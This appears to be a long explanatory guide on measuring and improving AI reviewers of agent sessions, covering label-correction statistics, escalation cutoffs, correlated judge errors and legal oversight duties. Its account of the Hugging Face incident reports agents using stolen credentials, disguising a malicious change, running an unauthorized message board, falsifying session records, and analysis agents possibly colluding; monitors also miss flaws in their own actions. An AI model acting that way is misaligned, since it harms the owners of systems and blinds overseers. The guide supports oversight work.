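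Calderon and colleagues also warn that a model may pass because the annotators are weak. The testers in Anthropic's planted-command study approved 86% of the dangerous commands, so a model that approved nearly everything would usually agree with them. A company should report how often its annotators agree with one another. When agreement is low, Calderon and colleagues recommend an ε below 0.1 and more cases.

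### Correcting the model's count

A model that passes can still be wrong about how common harm is. Suppose the shop's agents run 10,000 sessions and the model flags 6% of them. People check a random 200, including 12 that the model flagged. They find three harmful sessions, all among the 12, which suggests that the rate of harm is about 1.5% rather than 6%.

The method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced combines both sources. It averages the model's labels over all sessions and then corrects the result by the average difference between the human and model labels in the random sample:

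estimate = average model label + average of (human label − model label)

Here the model's average is 6%. In the sample, people found 3 bad sessions and the model flagged 12, so the correction is (3 − 12)/200 = −4.5 points and the estimate is 1.5%. The method requires that the shop picks the 200 sessions at random and that the human labels are right, but it makes no assumptions about how the model reaches its labels.

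The human labels alone also give 3/200 = 1.5%, and in this case they give it more precisely. The human label is 1 in 1.5% of sessions, so its variance is 0.015 × 0.985 = 0.015. The difference between the two labels is −1 in 4.5% of sessions, because of the nine false alarms, so its variance is 0.045 × 0.955 = 0.043. The false alarms make the correction noisier than the quantity that the shop wants to measure. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this problem by giving the model's labels a weight, λ:

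estimate = λ × average model label + average of (human label − λ × model label)

Setting λ = 1 gives the plain correction, and λ = 0 uses only the human labels. The best λ here is just under 0.25, so each flag counts as about a quarter of a bad session. This is because a quarter of the flagged sessions in the sample were bad and none of the unflagged sessions were.

| Method | Estimated share of bad sessions | Standard error |
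|---|---|---|
| Treat the model's flags as true | 6.0% | 0.24 points |
| Human labels alone | 1.5% | 0.86 points |
| Plain correction | 1.5% | 1.49 points |
| Best-weighted correction | 1.5% | 0.75 points |

The first row has the smallest standard error but by far the worst estimate. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns against treating predicted labels as real observations because this combination makes false findings more likely. The paper also gives formulas for how many human labels a study needs when it has model labels as well.

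Without the model's labels, people would have to check about 260 sessions instead of 200 to get a standard error of 0.75 points. The model's labels on 10,000 sessions therefore saved the shop about 60 human judgments.

The model helps by showing when the sample is unrepresentative. Suppose the random 200 had contained 20 flagged sessions, five of them bad. The human labels alone would give an estimate of 2.5%. But the model flags 6% of all sessions and 10% of this sample, so the sample contains too many flagged sessions. With λ = 0.25, the estimate is 0.25 × 6% + (5 − 0.25 × 20)/200, which is 1.5% again.

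With only three bad sessions, both the estimate and the best λ are uncertain. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, so the shop could take λ from last month's audit instead of fitting it to the same 200 sessions.

If a company already knows its reviewer's recall r and false-positive rate f, it can calculate the share of bad sessions as (share flagged − f)/(r − f). This needs no new human labels, but a small error in f can change the estimate considerably. If the reviewer flags 6% of the shop's sessions and has 100% recall, the estimated share of bad sessions is about 1.5% with a false-positive rate of 4.6%, but 1.1% with a rate of 5%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a more elaborate estimate that uses these rates and allows for a judge whose performance varies between kinds of output.

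### Why a model rarely halves the work

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculated how far such corrections can reduce the number of true labels needed. Their result covers yes-or-no scores, such as whether a session was safe. It assumes that the company has true labels for a random sample of cases and model labels for as many others as it likes, and that it wants an estimate that is right on average whatever mistakes the model judge makes.

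They prove that the model's labels can multiply the value of each true label by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is now the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. In the worked case, ρ² is 0.24 and the limit is 1.31. Even if the model labelled a billion sessions, 200 human labels would never be worth more than about 263.

Their main theorem shows that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge is right in at least half of all cases, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. The factor is therefore at most two, so the judge can at best halve the number of true labels needed.

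When bad sessions and flags are both rare, ρ² is roughly the judge's precision times its recall. If the judge is no more accurate than the agent, this product can't exceed 0.5. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sessions are bad, so the judge makes at least 100 mistakes. At best, it catches all 100 bad sessions and raises 100 false alarms, which gives 50% precision, 100% recall and a product of 0.5. If it misses 20 bad sessions, it must still raise at least 80 false alarms, so its precision is at most 50%, its recall is 80% and the product is at most 0.4.

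When harm is rare, the condition applies to nearly every reviewer, not only to a weak judge assessing a strong model. In the worked case, the limit holds because the reviewing model labels 95.5% of sessions correctly, which is lower than the 98.5% of the agent's sessions that are good. The auditor from the previous section, with 98% recall and 40% precision, would make 200 human labels worth about 320. The approval gate, with 83% recall and 2% precision, would make them worth about 203.

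A monitor that usually matches human judgments doesn't necessarily reduce the number of human labels needed. If 1.5% of sessions are bad and a monitor flags 1.5% at random, its labels match human judgments 97% of the time, and it flags the right number of sessions. But its flags carry no information about which sessions are bad, so it saves no human labels.

A high agreement rate is also weak evidence that a judge ranks agents correctly. A judge that agrees with the truth 95% of the time can overrate one agent by five percentage points and underrate another by five, so without correction, its ranking of two agents is reliable only if their scores differ by more than ten points. Dorner and colleagues show that the ranking can even reverse completely. If every agent correctly answers all the questions the judge gets right, plus some others, the judge marks those extra correct answers wrong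 and ranks the best agent last.

The factor-of-two limit doesn't apply in these situations:

- **The judge is more accurate than the agent.** This can happen when checking is easier than doing the work, or when a strong model judges a weak one. If the judge makes a third as many mistakes as the agent, the limit rises from two to six. In the worked case, a model that still caught every bad session but raised 50 false alarms instead of 450 would make 200 human labels worth about 745.
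- **People don't sample all sessions at the same rate.** The shop could check more of the sessions that touch production. The 1/(1 − ρ²) limit still holds within each group of sessions, and in the researchers' experiments with frontier models the judge rarely saved more than half the labels there either.
- **The company accepts assumptions about the judge.** If it takes the judge's error rates from an earlier test, it needs fewer new labels, but the estimate will be wrong if those rates have changed.

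In experiments with exam questions and chatbot comparisons, the gain from yes-or-no verdicts stayed below a factor of two, except when the strongest models of the time judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Earlier studies that Dorner and colleagues reviewed rarely found a gain above 50%. Using the judge's probability instead of its verdict raised the gain somewhat.

The saving can be small even when the theorem's conditions don't hold. The best judge in AgentRewardBench was more accurate than the agents it graded, which mostly failed their tasks. If a quarter of the sessions succeed, the judge's published precision and recall imply that it would reduce the number of human judgments needed by a factor of only about 1.8.

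### Looking for what the model missed

The 200 human labels in the worked case suggest that about 150 of the 10,000 sessions are bad. People found no bad sessions among the 188 unflagged ones they checked, but at 95% confidence, up to about 150 of all 9,400 unflagged sessions could still be bad. The model may have caught every bad session or only half of them. To rule out ten or more misses, people would have to read about 2,400 unflagged sessions and find no bad ones.

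Reading all 600 flagged sessions would find roughly 150 that need repair, but it wouldn't answer this question. The shop should keep that work separate from its random audit. If staff added 50 flagged sessions to the random 200 and treated all 250 as one random sample, they would expect to find about 15 bad ones and estimate that 6% of sessions were bad, four times the true rate.

People can audit risky sessions more often, as long as every session has a known chance of selection. Suppose 500 sessions touch production and 9,500 don't. Checking 20% of the first group and 1% of the second takes about 195 human judgments. In the estimate, each bad session found in the first group counts as five, and each one found in the second counts as 100. This gives a much better estimate of harm in production, but a single bad session in the second group adds a full percentage point to the overall estimate.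 The shop therefore has to decide which kind of harm it most needs to measure before sampling.

### Escalating the uncertain cases

An audit measures the model's mistakes but leaves its verdicts in place. With selective escalation, the model decides only the cases where its confidence is high enough. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, show how to choose the cutoff so that the verdicts it does give meet a target. If the shop wants the model to agree with people on at least 90% of the cases it decides, it can proceed as follows:

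1. People label a random sample of cases. The model judges the same cases and gives a confidence score for each.
2. The shop starts with a very high cutoff, such as 0.99, and counts how often the model disagrees with people on the cases above it.
3. It calculates an upper limit for the true disagreement rate, because a low count may be due to luck.
4. It lowers the cutoff step by step and stops before the upper limit exceeds 10%.
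5. In use, the model decides the cases above the cutoff and escalates the rest.

Suppose 200 of 500 labelled cases score above 0.9, and the model gets 12 of them wrong. That is an error rate of 6%, with an upper limit of about 9%, so the cutoff is acceptable. If 300 cases score above 0.8 and the model gets 27 wrong, the observed rate of 9% is below the target, but the upper limit of about 11% is above it, so the shop must keep the higher cutoff.

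The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it picks a cutoff above which the model agrees with people at a rate of at least 1 − α. Jung and colleagues set δ to 10%, so up to one calibration in ten may produce a cutoff that fails to reach that agreement rate.

The upper limit makes a big difference. On comparisons of chatbot answers with a target of 85%, the full method met the target in 91% of 1,000 trials. Choosing GPT-4's cutoff from the observed rate alone succeeded in only 54%. Using GPT-4's unadjusted confidence with a cutoff of 0.85 succeeded in 0.1%, because the model was badly overconfident.

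One way to get better confidence scores is to show the model a few labels from one annotator, ask it to predict that person's verdict on the new case, and repeat this for up to five annotators. Confidence is low when the predictions differ. This method roughly halved GPT-4's calibration error, the average gap between its stated confidence and how often it was right.

Their system starts with a small, cheap model and escalates to stronger ones when confidence is too low. If the strongest model's confidence is also too low, the case stays undecided. A company can send undecided cases to people, but the number of these cases grows quickly as the target rises. The table shows results on chatbot answers, with 500 human labels used for calibration.

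| Target agreement | Models decide | Left for people |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91.4% | 8.6% |
| 80% | 72.1% | 27.9% |
| 85% | 55.4% | 44.6% |
| 90% | 31.8% | 68.2% |

If the shop had similar results with its 10,000 sessions, a target of 90% would leave 6,820 for people to judge. At five minutes each, those would take nearly 570 hours. They may also take longer than average, since Jung and colleagues found that people disagreed with one another more often about the cases the models left undecided.

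The guarantee covers overall agreement with people across the decided cases. When harm is rare, a model that confidently approves everything can meet the target, just as it can pass the alternative annotator test. So the shop should also check what share of known bad cases the model flags or escalates.

A single target for everything also doesn't account for some mistakes doing more harm than others. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) tests whether language models escalate sensibly when they have to weigh their confidence against explicit losses. The basic rule is to escalate when the chance of a mistake times the loss it would cause exceeds the effort of a human review. If a review takes five minutes and a mistake would lose an hour of work, the model should escalate when its chance of being wrong is above 8%. If a mistake in the orders database would lose 200 hours of work, the threshold falls to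 0.04%. To confirm an error rate that low, the shop would need more than 7,000 labelled cases without a mistake.

### When the cases change

The guarantee also holds only if new cases come from the same mix as the labelled ones. Suppose the model's disagreement rate above the cutoff averages 6%, with 2% on ordinary coding, which makes up 80% of the cases, and 22% on production work, which makes up the rest. If production work rises to 60% of the cases, the average rises to 14% and the shop misses its 90% target, even though the model and the cutoff haven't changed.

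A new agent model, a new kind of task or an attacker who learns which actions pass can cause such a shift. Jung and colleagues tested one kind of shift by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and evaluating answers from others. The method still met its target in more than 90% of trials at every level in the table. But all the answers came from the same collection of chats, and a move from coding to production work may change the cases far more. The shop should keep auditing a random sample of the sessions the model decides by itself, and recalibrate when disagreement rises or the agent changes.

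There seem to be no published tests of the alternative annotator test, prediction-powered inference or Jung and colleagues' method on agent sessions. The closest experiment, in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), applied a related calibration method to coding tasks and text-based games, and violation rates were close to the chosen targets.

Studies that use judges on agent sessions vary in how many human labels they collect. *Skill Coverage* (2026) describes a procedure in which two people independently label a planned sample, and the researchers compare the model's labels with theirs before fixing the prompt and applying it to the remaining sessions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) had human scores for 15 of its 54 code-quality cases and used a model calibrated on those scores to label the other 39. Its agreement figures therefore mostly measure whether one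 model agrees with another, which the paper calls a real weakness.

The sample sizes above also assume that the cases are independent. Repeated attempts at the same task are very similar, as in Trajectory Labs' test of the approval gates. The shop should therefore sample many tasks, with few attempts at each, and calculate its margins of error from the number of tasks.

When an approval gate blocks a command, the agent will try something else, so a stricter cutoff can lead to actions that weren't in the labelled sample. After changing the cutoff, the shop should label some of these new actions before relying on the old calibration.

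## When the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the agent

A company that worries about a reviewer model's misses can add a second reviewer and stop an action if either one flags it. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of bad actions. If their errors are independent, the second catches 90% of what the first missed, and together they miss only 1%. But two models often miss the same actions. If m is the miss rate of each reviewer and ρ is the correlation between their misses (0 if they are independent, 1 if they miss exactly the same actions), then

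P(both miss) = m² + ρm(1 − m).

With m = 10% and ρ = 0.5, the share of bad actions that both reviewers miss is 1% + 0.5 × 9% = 5.5%. The second reviewer catches 90% of all bad actions but only 45% of those the first one missed.

Reviewers can make correlated mistakes because they lack the same evidence. Suppose that 5% of the bad actions at the online shop delete a colleague's branch, and the session record doesn't show whose branch it is. Both reviewers miss all of these. Each also independently misses about 5% of the other bad actions, so its total miss rate is about 10%. Just over 5% of bad actions get past both reviewers, and adding ten more who read the same record couldn't bring that figure below 5%.

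Another cause is similar training, which can affect the agent as well as the reviewers. If the shop's agent fails to handle refunds, a reviewer built on the same model may well overlook them too. The reviewer could then miss a larger share of that agent's mistakes than of errors that people planted.

### How often models err together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did accurate models from different companies. One model from Google and one from the AI company Writer gave the same answer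 to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. Using a reviewer from a different company than the agent therefore doesn't guarantee that the two will make different mistakes.

Plain agreement is a poor measure of similarity, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. *Error consistency* corrects for this:

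(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where two models agree on a case if both are right or both are wrong. The two reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 agree on 91% of bad actions. Independent reviewers with the same miss rates would agree on 82%, so the error consistency is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues extended this measure to multiple-choice questions in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Their version counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model assigns to each answer. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

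Those models date from early 2025 or before, but recent coding agents also tend to fail on the same work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents from four developers 280 series of 20 coding requests, in which each request built on the code from the last. On the first attempt, all ten agents completed 16% of the series and all ten failed another 16%. If their results had been independent, all ten would be expected to get the same result on fewer than one series. Some series are harder than others, but a reviewer faces the same difficulty.

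For a panel of k judges that vote, an effective number of independent votes summarises the overlap:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where ρ is now the average correlation between the errors of two judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one statement follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. Weighting the votes by accuracy helped little. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel.

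Kohli deliberately included many statements on which people disagree, so some of these shared errors may be defensible readings. Judges may share fewer errors on clear-cut cases. Still, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges comparing chatbot answers provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that differences in model family, prompt style or training seed didn't remove the shared errors.

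### Preference for similar work

Judges can also overrate models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. The models also answered the same questions as multiple choice, so the researchers could measure their accuracy objectively. The judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers correct for Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% for Llama 3.1 70B, although their accuracies were 41% and 51%. All nine judges tended to give higher marks to models more similar to them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The researchers couldn't show that similarity caused the higher marks, because they had no way to make a model less similar without harming its abilities.

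A shared mistake can produce this effect without favouritism, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. The judges also underrated more accurate models, which is how the ranking reversed in Dorner and colleagues' example.

A judge's bias toward its own work is harder to detect, because that work may really be better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore distinguishes recognised merit, where the judge prefers its own answer and that answer is better, from unearned credit, where it is worse. Suppose a judge compares its own answers with another model's on 100 tasks, and its own are better on 60. It prefers its own on 58 of those 60 and on 10 of the other 40. It has chosen its own answer 68 times, but only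 those last 10 choices are unearned. Even these don't prove bias, since a careless judge would also sometimes prefer another model's worse answer. A fair test has to compare how often the judge wrongly prefers its own answer with how often it wrongly prefers another model's.

In some tests, judges' apparent bias toward their own work disappears after controlling for quality. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Kimi K2.6 showed the largest raw preference for its own selections, but nearly every judge ranked those selections among the best. After controlling for quality and excluding two judges that barely distinguished good work from bad, the study found no remaining preference among judges for their own work. A second analysis of all ten judges found no significant preference on average, though the judges varied considerably.

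These results depend on how researchers measure quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used three other models as its standard, and any errors those models share with the judge would distort the result. Some studies cited in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) still found that judges preferred models from their own family after adjusting for quality. A company should check whether its judge is biased rather than assume that it is.

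When a model reviews an agent's action, how the action is presented may matter more than which model produced it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) tested monitors on four sets of coding and tool-use cases. The monitors missed more risky or incorrect actions when the action appeared as their own earlier turn in the conversation than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation. Telling the monitor that the same model had written the action didn't have this effect. A test on stored examples can therefore make a monitor look more reliable than it will be when it reviews its own work in the same conversation.

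### AI analysts after the Hugging Face incident

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows what can happen when investigators have to rely on models to review other models. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 session records, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged on an unauthorized message board. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, estimates that the session records alone contained as much text as 10,000 novels.

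Three people couldn't read that much, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model searched the full set of records twelve times, each time for a different behaviour, such as deceiving people or trying to warn them. It listed relevant passages and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other analysis agents then read the top-rated passages and some random ones, and wrote up their conclusions.

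The investigators read many of the messages themselves, as well as excerpts from the session records, most of them picked by the analysis agents and a few at random. The excerpts made little sense without their context, so the investigators found it hard to check the agents' conclusions. The analysis agents also produced well over a thousand pages of their own and often failed to highlight the most important findings. For several of the twelve searches, the investigators didn't have time to read much of the output.

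The investigators found some mistakes. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of records. An early search for deception failed to detect that some agents had falsified parts of their own session records. After the investigators learned of this, they searched for it specifically and found at least 96 cases.

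The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were examining. One of those agents used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, and described the change as something harmless. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the write-up, and its assessment was even less accurate. It said the write-up might have *overstated* the problem, partly because the agent that proposed the change had "approval from the board", which meant the other agents on the message board, many of which were taking part in the attack.

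METR stated three doubts about its own findings:

- The analysis agents had probably made other errors that nobody had caught.
- Their choice of anecdotes and their summaries may have made the agents' reasoning look too innocent, or their teamwork too impressive.
- They could have lied. The investigators noticed no lies but weren't confident that they would have. About 5% of the agents in the attack were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that analysed them, and METR worried that reading the records might make the analysis agents more inclined to collude.

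Better prompts helped somewhat. The investigators believed that a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that a similar investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time they had.

Albergotti concludes that using AI to counter AI "came up short". That is fair for judgments about motives, but the analysis agents did better on questions whose answers could be checked. For example, to find out whether OpenAI had given them all the relevant records, the investigators drew 100 random messages and had an analysis agent look for the session in which each was written. In an early set of about 285 records, the agent found the source of only three of the 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI later supplied a much larger set, in which the agent located the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and probably identified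 the source of six more.

The analysis agents also helped estimate when each action took place. The investigators asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates they checked were accurate to within a few minutes. Other estimates could be off by hours where the record contained few clues to the time.

### Making the reviewers less alike

Using a reviewer from another developer helps, but probably not by much. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 judge configurations to check labels for online shopping data, and found that the correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. If reviewers' misses were correlated to the same degree, two reviewers that each miss 10% of bad actions would both miss 5.8% of them if they came from the same family and 4.1% if they came from different families, compared with 1% if their misses were independent.

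*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviewers on 150 errors planted in 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts, all apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by Claude in a fresh session plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than its difference from Claude. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The evidence is also weak because Song had no raw output for the Claude reviews and excluded one run whose origin was uncertain.

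Withholding the agent's explanations stops a reviewer from adopting the agent's excuses, and Anthropic's results for auto mode support this. METR's analysts read the agents' full reasoning and were often too charitable, but METR didn't test whether they would have been stricter without it. The shop could test this on its own planted cases, but it shouldn't withhold the user's request, because the reviewer needs it to judge what the user authorized. When Song withheld the requirements, the two weaker reviewers scored slightly higher and the strongest didn't, but these differences are small and could be due to chance.

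Evidence that doesn't come from a model can reveal mistakes that all the models share. Cuadron and Gupta checked the code for each request with hidden tests taken from the original developers' work. Models that reviewed finished code without these tests were right about whether it was correct only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The agents' own tests hardly reduced the risk of an undetected mistake. But when Cuadron and Gupta told an agent that verification had failed and let it try once to repair the code, the share of series completed rose from 51% to 59% on average, with gains ranging from 1 to 22 percentage points. With these repairs, the share of series in which some earlier test broke also rose by 3 to 9 points.

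The shop can't expect the same benefit, because it has no hidden tests from people who have already solved the problem. It can still have a person write a few tests for charges and refunds before the agent starts. If the agent writes both the code and the tests, a passing test may only show that the two share the same mistake.

Network logs, payment records and copies of the database can show what happened even if the session record is wrong. METR estimated that about 7% of the session records it examined contained falsified tool calls, though all those it found were small experiments. The shop should store its logs where the agent can't change them. A network log can show an upload of customer addresses but not whether anyone had authorized it, so someone still has to compare the upload with the request.

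The random sessions that people read for the shop's audit can also reveal shared mistakes, whereas sessions chosen by a model will tend to omit whatever the model overlooks. If 5% of sessions contain a problem that every reviewer model misses, 60 random sessions have a 95% chance of including at least one. People can read short coding sessions in full, but not records like METR's, because a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words and would take about 50 hours to read. For such records, people can read random excerpts and use the logs for some of the missing context. They may still overlook the problem, as the studies of human reviewers show.

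### When a stronger relative is the better reviewer

A weak second reviewer helps only a limited amount, even if its errors are independent of the first reviewer's. The next table shows the effect of adding a second reviewer to one that misses 10% of bad actions. The miss rates are invented, and the correlations come from *SynthAVE*. When the two miss rates differ, the formula becomes P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

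| Second reviewer | Its own miss rate | Correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family, equally good | 10% | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Another family, equally good | 10% | 0.34 | 4.1% |
| Same family, better | 5% | 0.53 | 4.0% |
| Another family, worse | 20% | 0.34 | 6.1% |

Halving the second reviewer's miss rate helps about as much here as switching to another model family. A weaker model from another family does worse than an equally good one from the same family.

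An experiment with real models also found that a reviewer's ability can matter more than its independence. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write and review solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to return either the original solution or a corrected one.

| Writer | Reviewer | Solved before review | Solved after review | Fixed | Broken |
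|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

GPT-5.5's solutions succeeded more often when the reviewer was Claude, a model from another developer. But GPT-5.5 did harm when it reviewed Claude's solutions, breaking 13 correct programs and repairing only three. Claude without a reviewer also did slightly better than GPT-5.5 with Claude as its reviewer. The results might be less lopsided if the reviewer could only flag problems, since its mistakes would be false alarms instead of broken programs. Running the tests before accepting a revision would have prevented some of the damage.

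To choose a second reviewer, the shop can collect bad actions that its current gate missed and give them to both candidates, with the same instructions and evidence. Suppose there are 40 such actions. A strong model from the gate's own family catches 24, and a weaker one from another developer catches 18. Both catch 13 of the same actions, so the first catches 11 that the second misses, and the second catches five that the first misses. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. The shop therefore needs more cases to be confident that the first candidate is better, and it should also count how many harmless actions each candidate flags.

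The cases should include real mistakes by the shop's own agent, because a reviewer that shares the agent's blind spots may miss these even if it catches mistakes someone else planted. Some should come from customer complaints, payment records or human review. If a model finds or writes every case, the set will probably lack the mistakes that models tend to overlook. In the example, the gate and both candidates missed 11 of the 40 actions. People should examine those 11 and work out what evidence would have exposed them, since another model reading the same record may well miss them too.

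## Decisions that stay with people

A company may want a person to make a decision because the person knows or wants something the model can't find out, because the law requires a person, or because someone must be accountable for the result. Better reviewer models weaken only part of the first reason and don't affect the other two.

### What a better model can't find out

Suppose the online shop's approval gate can't determine who owns a branch. If a record names the owner, the shop can give the gate access to it, and a stronger model may infer the owner from older commits. But if two colleagues agreed over lunch that one of them would take over the branch and didn't write it down, no model can find this out by reading more carefully.

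Preferences are harder still, because people may not have formed them yet. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, had 12 people use an agent to work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Three participants noticed that the aquarium's prices changed from day to day, and they wanted different calculations, based on the average price, the highest price or weekend prices only. Other participants changed a task after seeing the first results, for example by adding dishes to a food order once they saw the menu. A better model could have asked these people what they wanted, but they would still have had to decide.

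People can hand some of these decisions to a model over time. Once the shop's owner has decided whether to refund a birthday present that arrived a day late, she can write down her answer and a model can apply it to similar cases. People then have to decide only new kinds of case, though someone still has to recognize that a case is new.

### Who answers for the result

A more accurate model makes fewer mistakes, but someone at the company still has to answer for them, because a model can't compensate a customer or be held accountable. That person doesn't need to approve every action, just as a shop manager is responsible for the till without watching every sale. But they need to understand how the agent is overseen, be able to stop it, and have the means to put things right.

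A human overseer who lacks the power to halt an agent or contest its results is only someone to blame when it fails. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) use Madeleine Clare Elish's term *moral crumple zone* for a person who absorbs the responsibility for failures that others shaped. They recommend that a company decide in advance who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials, demand a rerun or contest a result, and that it give those people time to do so.

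It also matters who can restart an agent. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) illustrates this with the Hugging Face incident. The security staff who let the evaluation continue weeks before the break-in knew that agents were using a shared software service as a message board. When the agents' activity later disrupted that service, OpenAI took it offline. The people who led that response didn't know about the message board. They fixed the vulnerability they had found and tightened access. The evaluations then resumed, and the agents set up another message board.

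The staff had repaired the service, but that didn't settle whether the evaluation was safe to continue. Singh proposes that a safety team assess the findings of research and security staff before any restart. The team could withhold its approval, and the company would have to record its reasons for going ahead. OpenAI has since said it is clarifying who can stop evaluations and who can authorize restarting them.

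### Where the law requires a person

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of *automation bias*, which the clause, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely on the system's output automatically;
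- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, oversight measures should be proportional to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The article generally requires that people be able to step in, not that they approve each decision. For remote biometric identification, however, the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection firm, requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with possible exemptions for police, migration, border control and asylum.

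Under the EU AI Act, a company that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the system and suspend it when certain risks arise. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act doesn't clearly oblige the company to carry out the oversight measures the provider designed. They also doubt that an agent can always halt in a safe state. For example, stopping an agent after it has sent money to a thief doesn't recover the money.

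These duties don't apply yet, because an amendment postponed them from August 2026. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

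The high-risk category depends on a system's intended use, so most coding agents and refund agents will probably fall outside it. But Gardhouse and colleagues explain that draft guidelines from the Commission treat a general-purpose agent as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's other materials suggest that such uses are foreseeable. A company that repurposes a general-purpose agent to screen job applicants can itself become the provider and take on a provider's duties.

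Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when EU or national law authorizes them, or when the person has explicitly consented. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

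This right doesn't depend on whether the AI Act classifies the system as high-risk. A refused €20 refund would hardly count as a significant effect, but closing the account of someone who sells through the shop for a living might.

California's narrower 2026 ban prohibits employers from leaving the decision to fire someone to AI alone. It wouldn't affect the shop's refunds, but it could affect a California company that lets an agent rate its staff.

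All of these rules allow a model to assist the person. Under Article 14, a model can sort cases, summarize a session or point out anomalies for the overseer, but it can't be the overseer, because the article requires natural persons. Under the GDPR, a decision may still count as automated if a person signs whatever the model recommends. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that an automated credit score can itself be the decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A company that wants to count a decision as human should therefore be able to show that its staff look at the evidence and sometimes disagree with the model.

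### Whether people can still do the job

A legal right to human review is of little use if the reviewer no longer understands the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that the more an automated industrial system does, the less its operator practises the work and follows what is going on. The operator still has to take over when something unusual happens, which is when skill and awareness matter most.

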